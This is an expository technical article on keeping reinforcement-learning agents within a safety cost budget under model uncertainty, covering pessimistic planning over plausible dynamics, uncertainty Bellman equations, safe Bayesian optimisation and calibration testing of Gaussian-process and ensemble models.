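# Reparameterising model uncertainty for safe policy optimisation in reinforcement learning

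## The problem: keeping a learning agent safe when its model is uncertain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to control a system by acting on it and observing the results. Reparameterising model uncertainty is a technique for settings where some mistakes are too harmful for the agent to learn by making them. The agent builds a model of the system from its data, but limited data leave many different models possible, and an agent that must not cause harm needs a plan that is safe under all of them. Finding one requires a search over functions, which is intractable. The technique replaces this search with the choice of an extra, imagined action, whose possible effect depends on how uncertain the model is. Ordinary planning algorithms can then solve the problem. Much of the work comes from Andreas Krause and his collaborators at ETH Zurich.

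### States, policies and the learning loop

Curi (2022), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Practical Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, takes the braking system of an autonomous car as a motivating example, and it will do for the vocabulary too. The state s is a description of the system at one moment, say the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle ahead. The action a is what the agent can choose, here the brake pressure. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. The system then moves to its next state s′:

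s′ = f(s, a) + ω

Here f is the dynamics function, which the agent does not know, and ω is random noise. Each step also yields a reward r(s, a), a number that is high when the car does what its designers want. A run lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. The reward return J(π, f) is the expected sum of rewards over a run in which policy π acts under dynamics f.

The value function gives the same expected sum from any state onwards. Under the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the reward for the current step plus the expected value of the next state, so an algorithm can learn values from single transitions without waiting for whole runs. Some papers use an endless run instead of a fixed horizon H and multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Curi translates between the two with γ = 1 − 1/H, so a horizon of 100 steps corresponds to a discount factor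 of 0.99.

An agent could improve its policy by trial and error on the real car, but test drives are expensive, and it would have to crash the car to learn about crashing. Model-based reinforcement learning lets the agent learn more from each drive. In episode n, the agent chooses a policy πₙ by planning in its current model, runs πₙ on the real system for H steps, and adds the H observed transitions (state, action, next state) to its data. It then refits the model and starts episode n + 1. The planner can simulate thousands of crashes in the model without doing any damage, but crashes in the real run are dangerous, and the agent's only protection against them is the quality of its planning.

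### Two kinds of uncertainty, and two kinds of model

Suppose the car is about to brake on a test track whose surface nobody has measured. The surface may grip like dry asphalt or like ice. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, and a few stops would remove most of it. But even if the car repeats the same stop fifty times, the stopping distance will vary a little because of gusts of wind and small errors in the actuators. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the system itself. More data give a better estimate of the size of this noise but do not reduce it.

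A model for safe planning has to keep the two apart. It needs a mean prediction μ(s, a) of the next state, an epistemic standard deviation σ(s, a) around that prediction, and a separate estimate of the noise. Researchers mostly use one of two model families:

- A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random and uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, to decide how far each observation informs predictions elsewhere. It returns a mean and a standard deviation at every input, with a small deviation near the data and a larger one far from them. It works well with little data, and for suitably regular functions there are proofs that its error bounds hold.
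- An ensemble consists of several neural networks (five in Curi's experiments) trained on the same transitions with different random weightings. Each network predicts a mean and a noise variance, and the disagreement between the means serves as the epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles cope with more dimensions and larger datasets than Gaussian processes do, but nothing guarantees that the networks disagree where they are wrong.

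With either family, the plausible model set consists of all dynamics functions that lie within β·σ(s, a) of μ(s, a) at every state and action, where β sets the width of this band. The model is calibrated if the set contains the true dynamics f with probability at least 1 − δ.

### A budget for harm

It is possible to express safety through the reward, by subtracting points for collisions, but then a large enough gain elsewhere can pay for a crash. The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which keeps a separate account. Each step incurs a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the cost return C(π, f) is the expected sum of costs over a run. The problem is then:

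maximise J(π, f) over policies π, subject to C(π, f) ≤ d

where d is the budget. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a concrete instance. Their remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind an obstacle of tyres, and the cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, argue that the separate account also guards against reward hacking, where an agent collects a high reward through behaviour its designers never wanted.

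The budget applies to an expectation, so a policy can satisfy it and still have an occasional bad run because of unfavourable noise. For general policies, both of these 2026 papers leave constraints on individual states to future work.

As written, the CMDP asks only that the policy at the end of learning is safe. Many CMDP algorithms deliver just that: they respect the budget once they have converged and may break it on the way. This is harmless in a simulator. On a real car the demand has to be stricter:

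C(πₙ, f) ≤ d for every episode n

Wendl and colleagues point out that poor reward during learning is tolerable, since later episodes can make up the lost performance, but an unsafe episode is not.

The stricter demand makes the problem qualitatively harder, because the agent must be confident that πₙ is safe before it has the data that running πₙ would produce. An agent that starts with no knowledge cannot do this for any policy, so it needs some prior knowledge from outside. Vignola and colleagues assume an initial model whose error has a known bound, and at least one policy that stays within the budget, by some margin, under every model inside that bound. An engineer might get these from a simulator or old recordings.

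*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presented an early method that combined a learned model with guarantees of this sort. It defines safety as stability and uses no cost budget. The method relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity like a pendulum's energy that is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers this quantity throughout a region around the goal, the system can never leave the region and must eventually reach the goal. Because the dynamics are uncertain, the method requires the decrease to hold even at the unfavourable end of a Gaussian process's confidence interval. It starts from a policy that is stable in a small region, gathers data inside it, and enlarges the region as the uncertainty shrinks.

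They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 data points the safe region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell during learning. However, the experiment used a narrower confidence band than the theory prescribes, so the guarantee held for each state separately rather than for all states jointly. A larger problem is that the method checks the decrease condition on a grid over the state space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wendl and colleagues add that the method relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step.

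### Three ways to plan with an uncertain model

Once the agent has its data and its model, it must choose πₙ. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) distinguish three approaches in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, and *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides the field in the same way.

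The most common approach is to pick the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over all the models the agent considers possible and weighted by their probability. This is called greedy exploitation, and it combines epistemic uncertainty and noise in a single expectation. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) compares against a version in which the agent follows the model's mean prediction and ignores the uncertainty around it. Greedy exploitation is popular because good algorithms for it exist, and for linear systems with quadratic costs it provably learns to perform as well as the best policy.

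In other tasks, averaging over the model's uncertainty can keep the agent from learning what it should. Curi and colleagues simulated a pendulum task with a reward only near the upright position and a penalty for using the motor. Without the penalty, an agent that used averaging learned to swing the pendulum up. With a high enough penalty, it learned to leave the pendulum hanging, because the average reward for swinging up was smaller than the penalty for doing so.

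Thompson sampling draws one model at random from the agent's current beliefs at the start of each episode and plans as if that model were true. Different episodes draw different models, so the agent tries different things. Planning is no harder than with averaging, but sampling an entire function from a Gaussian process over continuous states is intractable, so practical versions approximate it.

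The last approach drops the probabilities within the plausible set and plans for an extreme member of it. To explore, an agent can choose the policy and the model together so that the return is as high as possible:

maximise J(π, f̃) over policies π and over models f̃ in the plausible set

This approach is optimistic, but safety requires the pessimistic cost, which is the largest value of C(π, f̃) over all models f̃ in the set. If the set contains the true dynamics and the pessimistic cost is at most d, the true cost is also at most d. With a calibrated model, this guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

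### How an average can approve a dangerous policy

On the unmeasured track, suppose the data leave two possible models. Under the dry-road model, which has probability 0.95, the policy needs 20 metres to stop the car. Under the icy-road model, which has probability 0.05, it needs 60 metres. A barrier stands at 30 metres, so the policy's cost return is 0 under the first model and 10 under the second. The budget is 1.

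The average cost is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, half the budget, so an agent that averages over the models approves the policy. But if the road is icy, the policy costs ten times the budget in every run until the agent revises its beliefs. An agent that follows the mean prediction does even worse. Its predicted stopping distance is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 22 metres, well short of the barrier, so it predicts no cost. An agent that uses Thompson sampling approves the policy whenever it draws the dry-road model, which is 19 times in 20. The pessimistic cost is 10, so an agent that uses it rejects the policy.

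The same numbers would be acceptable if they described noise. The CMDP itself averages over noise, so a policy that incurs no cost in 95 runs out of 100 and a cost of 10 in the other five has a true cost return of 0.5 and satisfies the constraint. Averaging is wrong when the uncertainty comes from ignorance of the road surface, because the surface does not change between runs and good luck in one run cannot offset bad luck in another.

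A 5 per cent risk may sometimes be worth taking, and planning against a set still allows such risks. The set may miss the truth with probability δ, so a designer who accepted δ = 0.1 could leave out the icy road, but at δ = 0.01 it has to stay in. The designer fixes δ in advance, and it limits the chance of breaking the budget however bad the consequences are. With an average, a low probability can offset a severe outcome, so with these numbers any cost up to 20 on the icy road would be acceptable.

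Some experimental evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. Vignola and colleagues simulated two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version of their algorithm that enforced the budget only under the Gaussian process's mean dynamics exceeded it in both tasks, while the full algorithm, which enforced the budget under each of a collection of sampled models, stayed within it throughout. On the real race car, constraining only the ensemble's mean estimate of the cost led to higher costs during training than constraining every member's estimate. The car result is weaker evidence because the experiment used only three random seeds, compared with five in the simulations.

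### Why standard planners cannot search for the worst model

The pessimistic cost is easy to find with two models but hard to find in practice, because the plausible set normally contains infinitely many. Each model is a function that assigns a next state to every combination of state and action. A crude grid with ten values for each of four state variables and one action variable has 100,000 cells. If the data left only two possible next states per cell, there would be 2 to the power of 100,000 candidate functions. The agent also cannot judge a change to the function in one cell by its immediate effect, because that change can redirect every later step of a run.

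The worst model also depends on the policy. If a car passes an obstacle on the left, the harmful error is a drift to the right, and the reverse is true if it passes on the right. The agent therefore has to search for the worst model again each time it revises its policy.

A standard planner is any method designed to maximise one expected return in one simulated system. It takes the simulator as given and looks for good actions inside it, so it does not search for the worst plausible model. Averaging and Thompson sampling are appealing largely because they supply such a simulator. Curi et al. call the joint search over policies and models intractable in general, and note that algorithms designed for averaging do not generally solve it. Six years later, Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. still describe the maximisation over plausible models as intractable, and both replace it with an approximation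 or a bound. Since a standard planner can choose only actions, it can search for the worst model only if choosing a model is made into an action.

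## Choosing where to place the uncertainty: dynamics, value functions or policies

The search over models is hard because the uncertainty is placed in the dynamics function f, but a designer can place it elsewhere. The agent ultimately needs two numbers for a policy π, its reward return J(π, f) and its cost return C(π, f). It can derive them from an uncertain model of the dynamics, estimate the value of each state under π with an error margin, or learn how the returns depend on the policy's parameters without modelling the individual steps of a run. These options need different data and support safety claims of very different strength.

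### Dynamics: one model set gives every policy an interval

Suppose the agent is uncertain about f and has a plausible model set. (How to build one is a separate problem.) Running a fixed policy π in one model f̃ from the set gives one reward return and one cost return. Running it in all of them gives two intervals:

min J(π, f̃) ≤ J(π, f) ≤ max J(π, f̃)

min C(π, f̃) ≤ C(π, f) ≤ max C(π, f̃)

Each minimum and maximum ranges over all f̃ in the set, and both lines hold whenever the set contains f. On the unmeasured track, the braking policy's cost interval runs from 0 to 10. The upper end of the cost interval is the pessimistic cost. An optimistic agent plans for the upper end of the reward interval.

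J and C already average over noise, so the width of the intervals comes only from epistemic uncertainty. With enough data, the intervals shrink towards a point, even on a gusty track. If the agent also discards every model it ruled out in an earlier episode, as in Wendl and colleagues' method, the intervals can never widen.

The intervals also hold for all policies at once, because every interval is correct if the set contains f. A planner can therefore compare a million candidate policies, most of which have never run on the real system, without raising the probability of an error above δ. The data are transitions, and a transition that one policy produced is equally useful for judging another.

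In return, the designer has to make assumptions about f. Wendl and colleagues assume known limits on how steeply the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and a known bound on the norm of f, which measures how complex f is relative to the kernel. The ends of an interval are also hard to compute. Small errors can add up over a run. If the model predicts a car's sideways position to within 2 cm per step, a plausible model may err to the left every time, and a car that does not steer against the drift is a metre off course after 50 steps. Finding the ends of the interval means finding such models, which a standard planner can do only if a second, imagined policy η picks the model at each step.

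### Value functions: a Bellman equation for variance

A planner that learns values through the Bellman equation could perhaps learn their uncertainty in the same way. This requires a probability distribution Φ over possible dynamics in place of a set with hard edges. Write p(s′ | s, a) for the probability of each next state, which combines f and the noise. Each p drawn from Φ gives the policy a value function V^p, so Φ induces a distribution over the value of every state. The quantity of interest is its variance:

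U(s) = Var_p[V^p(s)]

*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) derived a recursive equation that gives an upper bound on this kind of variance. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) derived an exact equation, and *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) extended that work to neural networks. The exact equation takes four steps to derive. Below, averages over next states also include the policy's random choice of action.

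1. The Bellman equation for one model is V^p(s) = r(s) + γ·E_{s′∼p}[V^p(s′)]. If the reward is known, only the second term varies between models, so U(s) = γ²·Var_p(E_{s′∼p}[V^p(s′)]).

2. Assume that beliefs about transitions from different states and actions are independent, and that a run never visits the same state twice. The value of s′ then depends only on transitions that come after s, so it is independent of the probabilities of leaving s for each s′.

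3. Draw a model p from Φ, draw s′ from p, and consider the total variance of V^p(s′). The law of total variance splits it in two ways. Splitting by model gives the variance between models, which is U(s)/γ², plus the average variance within a model. Splitting by next state gives the variance of the mean values V̄(s′), plus the average of U(s′). With p̄ as the average of the transition probabilities over Φ:

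   U(s)/γ² + E_p[Var_{s′∼p}(V^p(s′))] = Var_{s′∼p̄}(V̄(s′)) + E_{s′∼p̄}[U(s′)]

4. Rearranging gives the uncertainty Bellman equation:

   U(s) = γ²·u(s) + γ²·E_{s′∼p̄}[U(s′)]

   u(s) = Var_{s′∼p̄}(V̄(s′)) − E_p[Var_{s′∼p}(V^p(s′))]

This has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation, with the local uncertainty u in place of the reward and γ² in place of the discount factor, so existing value-learning code can solve it.

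The second assumption in step 2 looks odd for a car that circles a track. Luis and colleagues call it unrestrictive because adding the step number to the state makes every state new. That seems a little generous, because copies of the same place at different steps share the same unknown physics, which makes the independence assumption doubtful.

The earlier equations used a larger local uncertainty, w(s) = Var_p(E_{s′∼p}[V̄(s′)]), and so overestimated the variance. Suppose a state leads to one of two successors with known probability ½ each, and the agent's beliefs about their values are independent, each with variance 100. The value of the first state is the average of the two, so with γ = 1 its variance is 50. Here w is 0, so the older equation gives 100. The exact u is −50, which reduces this to the correct 50. In a small example with four possible models, Luis and colleagues found a true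 variance of 15.7, while the older bound gave 21.3, about 36 per cent too high. The two are equal when both the dynamics and the policy are deterministic.

### QU-SAC: from variance to cautious or exploratory policies

Luis and colleagues built the equation into an algorithm called Q-Uncertainty Soft Actor-Critic (QU-SAC). It trains an ensemble of five dynamics networks and simulates short runs in each. For every dynamics network it trains a critic, a network that predicts the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. A further network learns the variance U(s, a), and the policy then maximises:

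Q̄(s, a) + λ·√U(s, a)

plus a term that keeps its actions varied. Q̄ is the critics' average. A positive λ draws the policy towards uncertain actions, and a negative λ keeps it away from them.

In the neural version, QU-SAC, the theoretically correct local uncertainty was often tiny, around 0.001, and hard to learn from. QU-SAC therefore replaces it with the variance between the critics' predictions, which again gives an upper bound instead of the theory's exact result.

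The exact equation did well in small environments where the agent can store a value for every state. In DeepSea, a grid in which the agent must repeatedly take a small penalty to reach a distant reward, using the equation gave the lowest regret (reward lost through not yet knowing the best policy) at every grid size, over 1,000 episodes and five random seeds. It also gave the lowest regret in a seven-room maze where the agent can revisit states, which breaks the assumption in step 2.

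QU-SAC performed best on four of six simulated control tasks with rare rewards and a penalty for effort. Luis and colleagues also tested a cautious version, with λ = −1, on 12 fixed datasets of simulated robot movement, where the agent could not collect new data. Propagating the critics' variance over time helped a lot when it was the only source of caution. QU-SAC's average normalised score was 70.4, compared with 55.8 when the variance was used directly and 48.8 when uncertainty was ignored. Propagation did not help when each dynamics network had two critics and the algorithm took the lower prediction, a common and simple form of caution. The scores were then 70.2, 72.7 and 70.7 respectively.

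None of these experiments had a cost budget. The same equation works for costs, but a variance is a weak basis for a safety guarantee. In the braking example, the cost has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the designer adds λ standard deviations to the mean, the policy is rejected when λ is above roughly 0.23 and approved otherwise, but the designer cannot determine λ from the variance. Cantelli's inequality gives a bound for any distribution from its mean and variance. At δ = 0.01, this bound is about ten standard deviations above the mean, a cost of 22, which is more than twice the policy's cost on ice. The bound also depends on how accurate Φ is.

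### Learning uncertain costs without a dynamics model

Much recent work drops the dynamics model, trains several critics directly on real transitions, and uses their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. When critics estimate costs, a policy optimised for low cost tends to select actions whose cost the critic has underestimated, and the Bellman update then spreads the error to earlier states. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) counters this bias by having each critic predict a distribution of costs and dropping the lowest predictions.

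Another remedy is to use the highest prediction among the cost critics, as *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does when it decides whether an action is safe. The paper describes this as a heuristic, which seems right because the maximum protects against one critic's mistake but not against a mistake they all share. *BCPPO* (2026) leaves the cost estimates unchanged and penalises the policy for disagreement between critics, while a separate controller limits the mean cost.

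Uncertainty estimates can also be used to make exploration more optimistic. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) studied a maze with a short, risky path and a long, safe one. A cautious agent overestimated the cost of the long path and took neither. Their algorithm explores using an optimistic estimate of cost, the critics' mean minus a multiple of their spread. This helps the agent find the safe path eventually, but an agent that must stay within its budget in every episode needs the upper end of the cost interval, not the lower.

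How far can anyone trust the disagreement of neural networks? Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, examined this for exploration and found three separate faults:

- In a simple regression test, an ensemble of ten networks became confident in the gaps between clusters of data, where it had seen nothing. Adding fixed random functions with a chosen smoothness to the networks preserved the uncertainty there.
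- When the networks learned values, these random functions leaked into the learning targets and acted as noise in the reward. Training separate networks for the reward and the uncertainty reduced the problem.
- As the agent explored, its target kept moving, and the networks gradually lost the ability to adapt. Partly resetting their weights at intervals restored it.

With all three repairs, the DEVOTE algorithm visited more of the state space than every baseline in two of three tasks without rewards and matched the best baseline in the third. It also earned the highest return in two harder robot tasks. However, the paper offers no guarantee of calibration. The first fault is more serious for safety than for exploration, because false confidence about a gap makes an explorer miss something useful but can make a cost critic accept an action that causes a crash.

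When the dynamics are already known, it makes sense to place the uncertainty in the value function. *Count Counts* (2025) applies the uncertainty Bellman equation to reasoning by language models, where the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. A set of plausible dynamics would therefore contain only one function, and a simpler form of the equation suffices.

### Policies: learning returns from parameters

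Engineers often tune a controller that has only a few adjustable numbers, such as how hard to brake for a given distance, which can be written as a vector θ. Safe Bayesian optimisation treats the reward return and the safety margin as unknown functions of θ and fits a Gaussian process to each. With a cost budget d, the safety margin is g(θ) = d − C(π_θ, f), which must not fall below zero. The agent runs the controller, records one noisy measurement of each function, and picks the next θ without needing a model of the dynamics.

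In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended the earlier SafeOpt algorithm from a single limit on performance to several separate safety constraints. They did so because an aggressive controller can track its target well on average and still overshoot a physical limit. They tested the method on a quadrotor.

If m(θ) is the predicted safety margin and s(θ) its standard deviation, the safe set contains every θ for which

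m(θ) − β·s(θ) ≥ 0

With β = 2, a setting close to one already tried might have m = 0.6 and s = 0.2, so its lower bound is 0.2 and the agent may try it. A more distant setting with m = 0.5 and s = 0.3 has a lower bound of −0.1, so the agent may not try it. After a run at the closer setting, s at the distant one might fall to 0.2, which would raise its lower bound to 0.1 and bring it into the safe set.

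Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers settings that might beat the best one so far and settings that might enlarge the set. It then tries the one whose performance is most uncertain, as *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes. SafeOpt has to start from a setting known to be safe, and it can miss a better controller if every route to it passes through settings it cannot certify as safe.

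Baumann and Schön (2024), in *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, point out that the first setting may perform very badly. For a mobile robot, a setting under which it barely moves would be enough. They study a system whose surroundings change, for instance from a dry surface to a frozen one, and require the first setting to be safe in all of these contexts.

With a valid β, the lower bound holds for all θ with probability at least 1 − δ, so it is a hard bound like the one from a dynamics set. However, according to Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, real implementations generally set β to a constant such as 2, which voids the guarantee, and simulations showed violations of the bounds even in fairly benign settings. A theoretically valid β requires a bound on the norm of the unknown function, and Fiedler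 and colleagues argue that engineers currently cannot derive one from what they know about a system. The objection applies to dynamics sets too, since Wendl and colleagues assume a known bound of the same kind. For policy parameters, Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety only on limits on the noise and on how steeply the function can change, both of which an engineer can more plausibly supply.

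The approach also scales badly, because the number of runs needed to cover the space of settings grows quickly with the number of parameters. Like the Lyapunov method, SafeOpt usually checks a grid, so it struggles with many parameters as that method does with many state variables. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, 2024) reduces the number of runs by assuming that performance is a sum of functions of a few parameters each, and uses this to tune coupled controllers for an electric motor. Neural policies have far too many parameters for this reduction to be enough. The policy in QU-SAC's control experiments has two hidden layers of 128 units, with 16,384 weights between those layers alone.

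Part of the waste comes from reducing a run to a few totals. If a car skids at step 12, the skid provides information about the road that is relevant to every controller that might drive there. Safe Bayesian optimisation records only that the controller parameters θ used in that run had a poor safety margin. Wendl and colleagues likewise criticise such methods for typically ignoring the problem's sequential structure.

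### Comparing the three placements

| | Dynamics | Value functions | Policy parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown function | Next state, given state and action | Expected return from each state under one policy | Returns, given θ |
| One data point | A transition | A transition | A whole run |
| Generalises to new policies | Yes, every policy gets an interval from the same set | Only after re-estimating values for the new policy | Only to settings similar to those tried |
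| Safety claim | Hard bound with probability 1 − δ, if the model is calibrated | A variance or a disagreement between critics | Hard bound with probability 1 − δ, if β is valid |
| Use in a standard planner | One model at a time, but not the whole set | Directly, as a bonus or penalty | None, since there is no simulator |
| Main obstacle | Finding the ends of the interval | Trustworthy uncertainty from neural networks | Number of parameters |

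Safe Bayesian optimisation is hard to beat for a controller with three or four parameters and a safe starting point, because it avoids modelling the dynamics. An agent with a neural policy and a cost budget for every episode needs a bound on the cost of policies it has never run, and of the three options, only placing the uncertainty in the dynamics provides one. Value functions can still help compute this bound. Wendl and colleagues place the uncertainty in the dynamics and then learn a value function that bounds the pessimistic cost from above.

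## Building a set of plausible models and testing it

The bound on a policy's cost holds only if the plausible model set contains the true dynamics f, so the designer needs a mean prediction μ, an epistemic standard deviation σ and a width β that together make the set large enough. For Gaussian processes, there are formulas for all three and a proof that the resulting set contains f under certain assumptions, whereas ensembles rely on a recalibration procedure that has no such proof.

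### Mean and variance of a Gaussian process

Write z for a state and action together. The designer chooses a prior mean μ₀, perhaps from a simulator, and a kernel k(z, z′) that measures how similar two inputs are. After n episodes of H steps, the agent has nH inputs Z and, for each component of the state, a list y of observed next values. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of inputs in Z, k(z) the list of kernel values between z and those inputs, I the identity matrix and σ_w² the variance of the noise. Vignola and colleagues use the standard formulas, separately for each component:

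μₙ(z) = μ₀(z) + k(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ (y − μ₀(Z))

σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k(z)

The first formula corrects the prior mean using its past errors, giving most weight to errors at similar inputs. Suppose we have one observation, with k(z, z) = 1 and σ_w² = 0.01. At an input with similarity 0.9 to the observed input, the formula corrects the mean by 89 per cent of the observed error, and σ falls from 1 to about 0.44. At similarity 0.1, the correction is 10 per cent of the error, and σ stays above 0.99.

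The second formula does not contain the outcomes y, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, σ depends on where the agent has been and not on how accurate its predictions were. It shrinks on a stretch of track the car has driven often, even if the car keeps ending up somewhere unexpected.

### How wide the band must be

If f could be any function, data at some inputs would not limit its values at others, so the proof has to assume that f is fairly regular. A kernel defines a family of functions, built by adding up bumps of the kernel's shape, and each function has a norm that grows with its height and with how abruptly it changes. The proof assumes that every component of the prior mean's error, f − μ₀, has a norm of at most B. If k(z, z) = 1, the smallest norm of a function that equals 1 at one input and −1 at another is about 1.4 when the inputs have similarity 0, and about 4.5 when they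 have similarity 0.9. A small B therefore excludes a road whose grip changes suddenly.

Under this assumption and Gaussian noise, Vignola and colleagues set the width to:

βₙ = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(d_x/δ)))

Here d_x is the number of state components and δ the accepted probability of failure. The symbol γ now stands for the maximum information gain, not the discount factor. It measures how much the agent could learn about the function from nH observations at the most informative inputs:

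γ = max ½ ln det(I + K/σ_w²), over all sets of nH inputs

With the same kernel and noise as above, ½ ln det(I + K/σ_w²) is 2.3 for one observation, 4.6 for a hundred observations at one input, and 231 for a hundred at inputs with no similarity to each other. Smooth kernels keep γ small because each observation also reduces uncertainty at distant inputs. For the common squared exponential kernel on a bounded domain, γ grows only like a power of the logarithm of the number of observations.

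With four state components, B = 2, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, β = 2 + √(2 × (10 + 1 + 4.38)) ≈ 7.5. Reducing δ to 0.01 raises β only to 7.8, but increasing γ to 40 with δ still at 0.05 raises it to 11.5. These values are all far above the constant of 2 that practitioners often use. The larger β ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the band contains f at every input, in every component and in every episode simultaneously, so δ limits the total risk over the whole of learning.

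In Curi's version of the formula, the square root has an extra factor that grows with the noise. Vignola and colleagues can leave out this factor because their Gaussian process uses the true noise variance. If an engineer enters too small a σ_w, the band will be too narrow.

The norm bound B is harder to supply, for the reason Fiedler and colleagues give. In experiments with δ = 0.01 and a misspecified norm bound, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found a rate of safety violations far above 1 per cent. Choosing a huge B does not solve the problem, because the band can become so wide that the algorithm cannot certify anything new as safe and stops exploring.

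Some newer methods don't require B to be known. *PACSBO* (2024) proposed one, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately over-estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting method is safe. The 2025 paper also reports an earlier finding that a fitted function has a lower norm than the true one. A designer who takes B from the fitted model will therefore set it too low, which can make the method unsafe.

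### Ensembles and recalibration

In an ensemble, μ is the average of the members' mean predictions and σ² is the variance between them. The scale of this spread is unreliable, so Curi adjusts it using a validation set that the networks did not train on. For several probability levels, he counts how often the observed next state falls below the value that the model assigns to that level. If the model is right, this happens 10 per cent of the time at the 10 per cent level, for example. He then multiplies σ by the factor α that brings the observed frequencies closest to the probability levels, which is equivalent to choosing β.

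Recalibration does not prove that the set contains f, and Curi states that neural networks have no such guarantee. Little has changed since. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves safety for Gaussian processes and suggests recalibration for neural models. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) again assumes a calibrated model and mentions recalibration for neural networks.

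Curi's α is also a compromise across all probability levels, while safety depends on the rare large errors. It seems better to choose β from those errors directly, for instance as the 99th percentile of held-out errors measured in units of σ. Conformal prediction does this with a small correction for sample size. It guarantees that a new transition falls inside the band with the chosen probability if it is exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same source. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) collects calibration data from randomised runs with varied starts and goals to make this plausible. Even then, the guarantee is an average over transitions, while calibration requires f to be inside the band at every state and action.

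### A coverage test

A practitioner can test a model by measuring the share of held-out transitions that fall inside its band. The observed next states contain noise, however, and the band μ ± βσ is meant for f alone. Near plentiful data σ is tiny, so many observations will fall outside the band even if f is inside. A simple remedy is to count a transition as covered if

|s′ − μ(s, a)| ≤ β·σ(s, a) + 2υ

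in each component, where υ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is Gaussian and f is in the band, at least 95 per cent of transitions should pass in every component.

The held-out data should be whole runs, because neighbouring transitions within a run are nearly identical. The practitioner should then compute coverage separately for rarely visited regions. Suppose 9,700 of 9,800 transitions on dry road pass, and 120 of 200 on wet road do. Overall coverage is 98 per cent, but coverage on wet road is only 60 per cent. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise warns that good overall calibration does not imply good calibration in rare, safety-critical cases. Even for a rare case, the practitioner needs about 300 independent transitions without a miss to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 per cent.

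Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the coverage of a released five-member ensemble that Li, Krause and Hutter had built to model a four-legged robot. For a normal distribution, 68 per cent of errors should lie within one standard deviation (σ), but only 16 per cent of one-step errors did, and σ would have had to be 6.6 times larger to reach 68 per cent. The spread was much better at ranking predictions, and its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90 over 100-step forecasts. Li, Krause and Hutter had used the spread only as a penalty on the reward and had not claimed a calibrated interval. Singh tested one robot with one gait and made no allowance for noise, which may explain part of the gap.

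The ensemble's own noise estimate was a poor source for υ. It was more than 1,800 times smaller than the one-step error, because the training loss was lowest when the estimated noise was zero. Repeating the same manoeuvre on the real system gives a more reliable figure.

Singh partly corrected this by rescaling, with a separate factor for each forecast length. Fitted on nine episodes and tested on a tenth, the factors restored coverage within one standard deviation. Within two standard deviations, coverage at 100 steps was 84 per cent instead of 95, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. In a further test with retrained models and episodes held out from their training, only 72 of 180 checks were calibrated.

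### Why one step is enough

The later methods need the band to be right only one step ahead. If f is in the band at every state and action, a planner that may pick any next state within the band can always pick the one that f would produce. If an imagined run starts at the real starting state and has the same noise, the planner can therefore reproduce the real run one step at a time. The real run is then among the runs that the planner considers, so the worst of them is at least as bad as the real one. The methods don't need a band for the state after 50 steps, which Curi notes is usually hard to work out for nonlinear models.

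This argument requires the true dynamics to be in the band everywhere the run might go, which is a much stronger condition than high coverage per transition. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of landing outside the band, a 50-step run would stay inside throughout only about 60 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent requires a miss rate near 0.1 per cent, and a test would need about 3,000 independent transitions without a miss to support a rate that low.

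One-step calibration also does not make any particular imagined run accurate. The real and imagined runs separate at the first step, so after that the real state can lie outside the one-step band around the imagined one. In Singh's test, coverage within one standard deviation fell to 4.6 per cent at 100 steps. The released code gives every member the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, so the spread at step 100 is still a one-step spread. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33 per cent.

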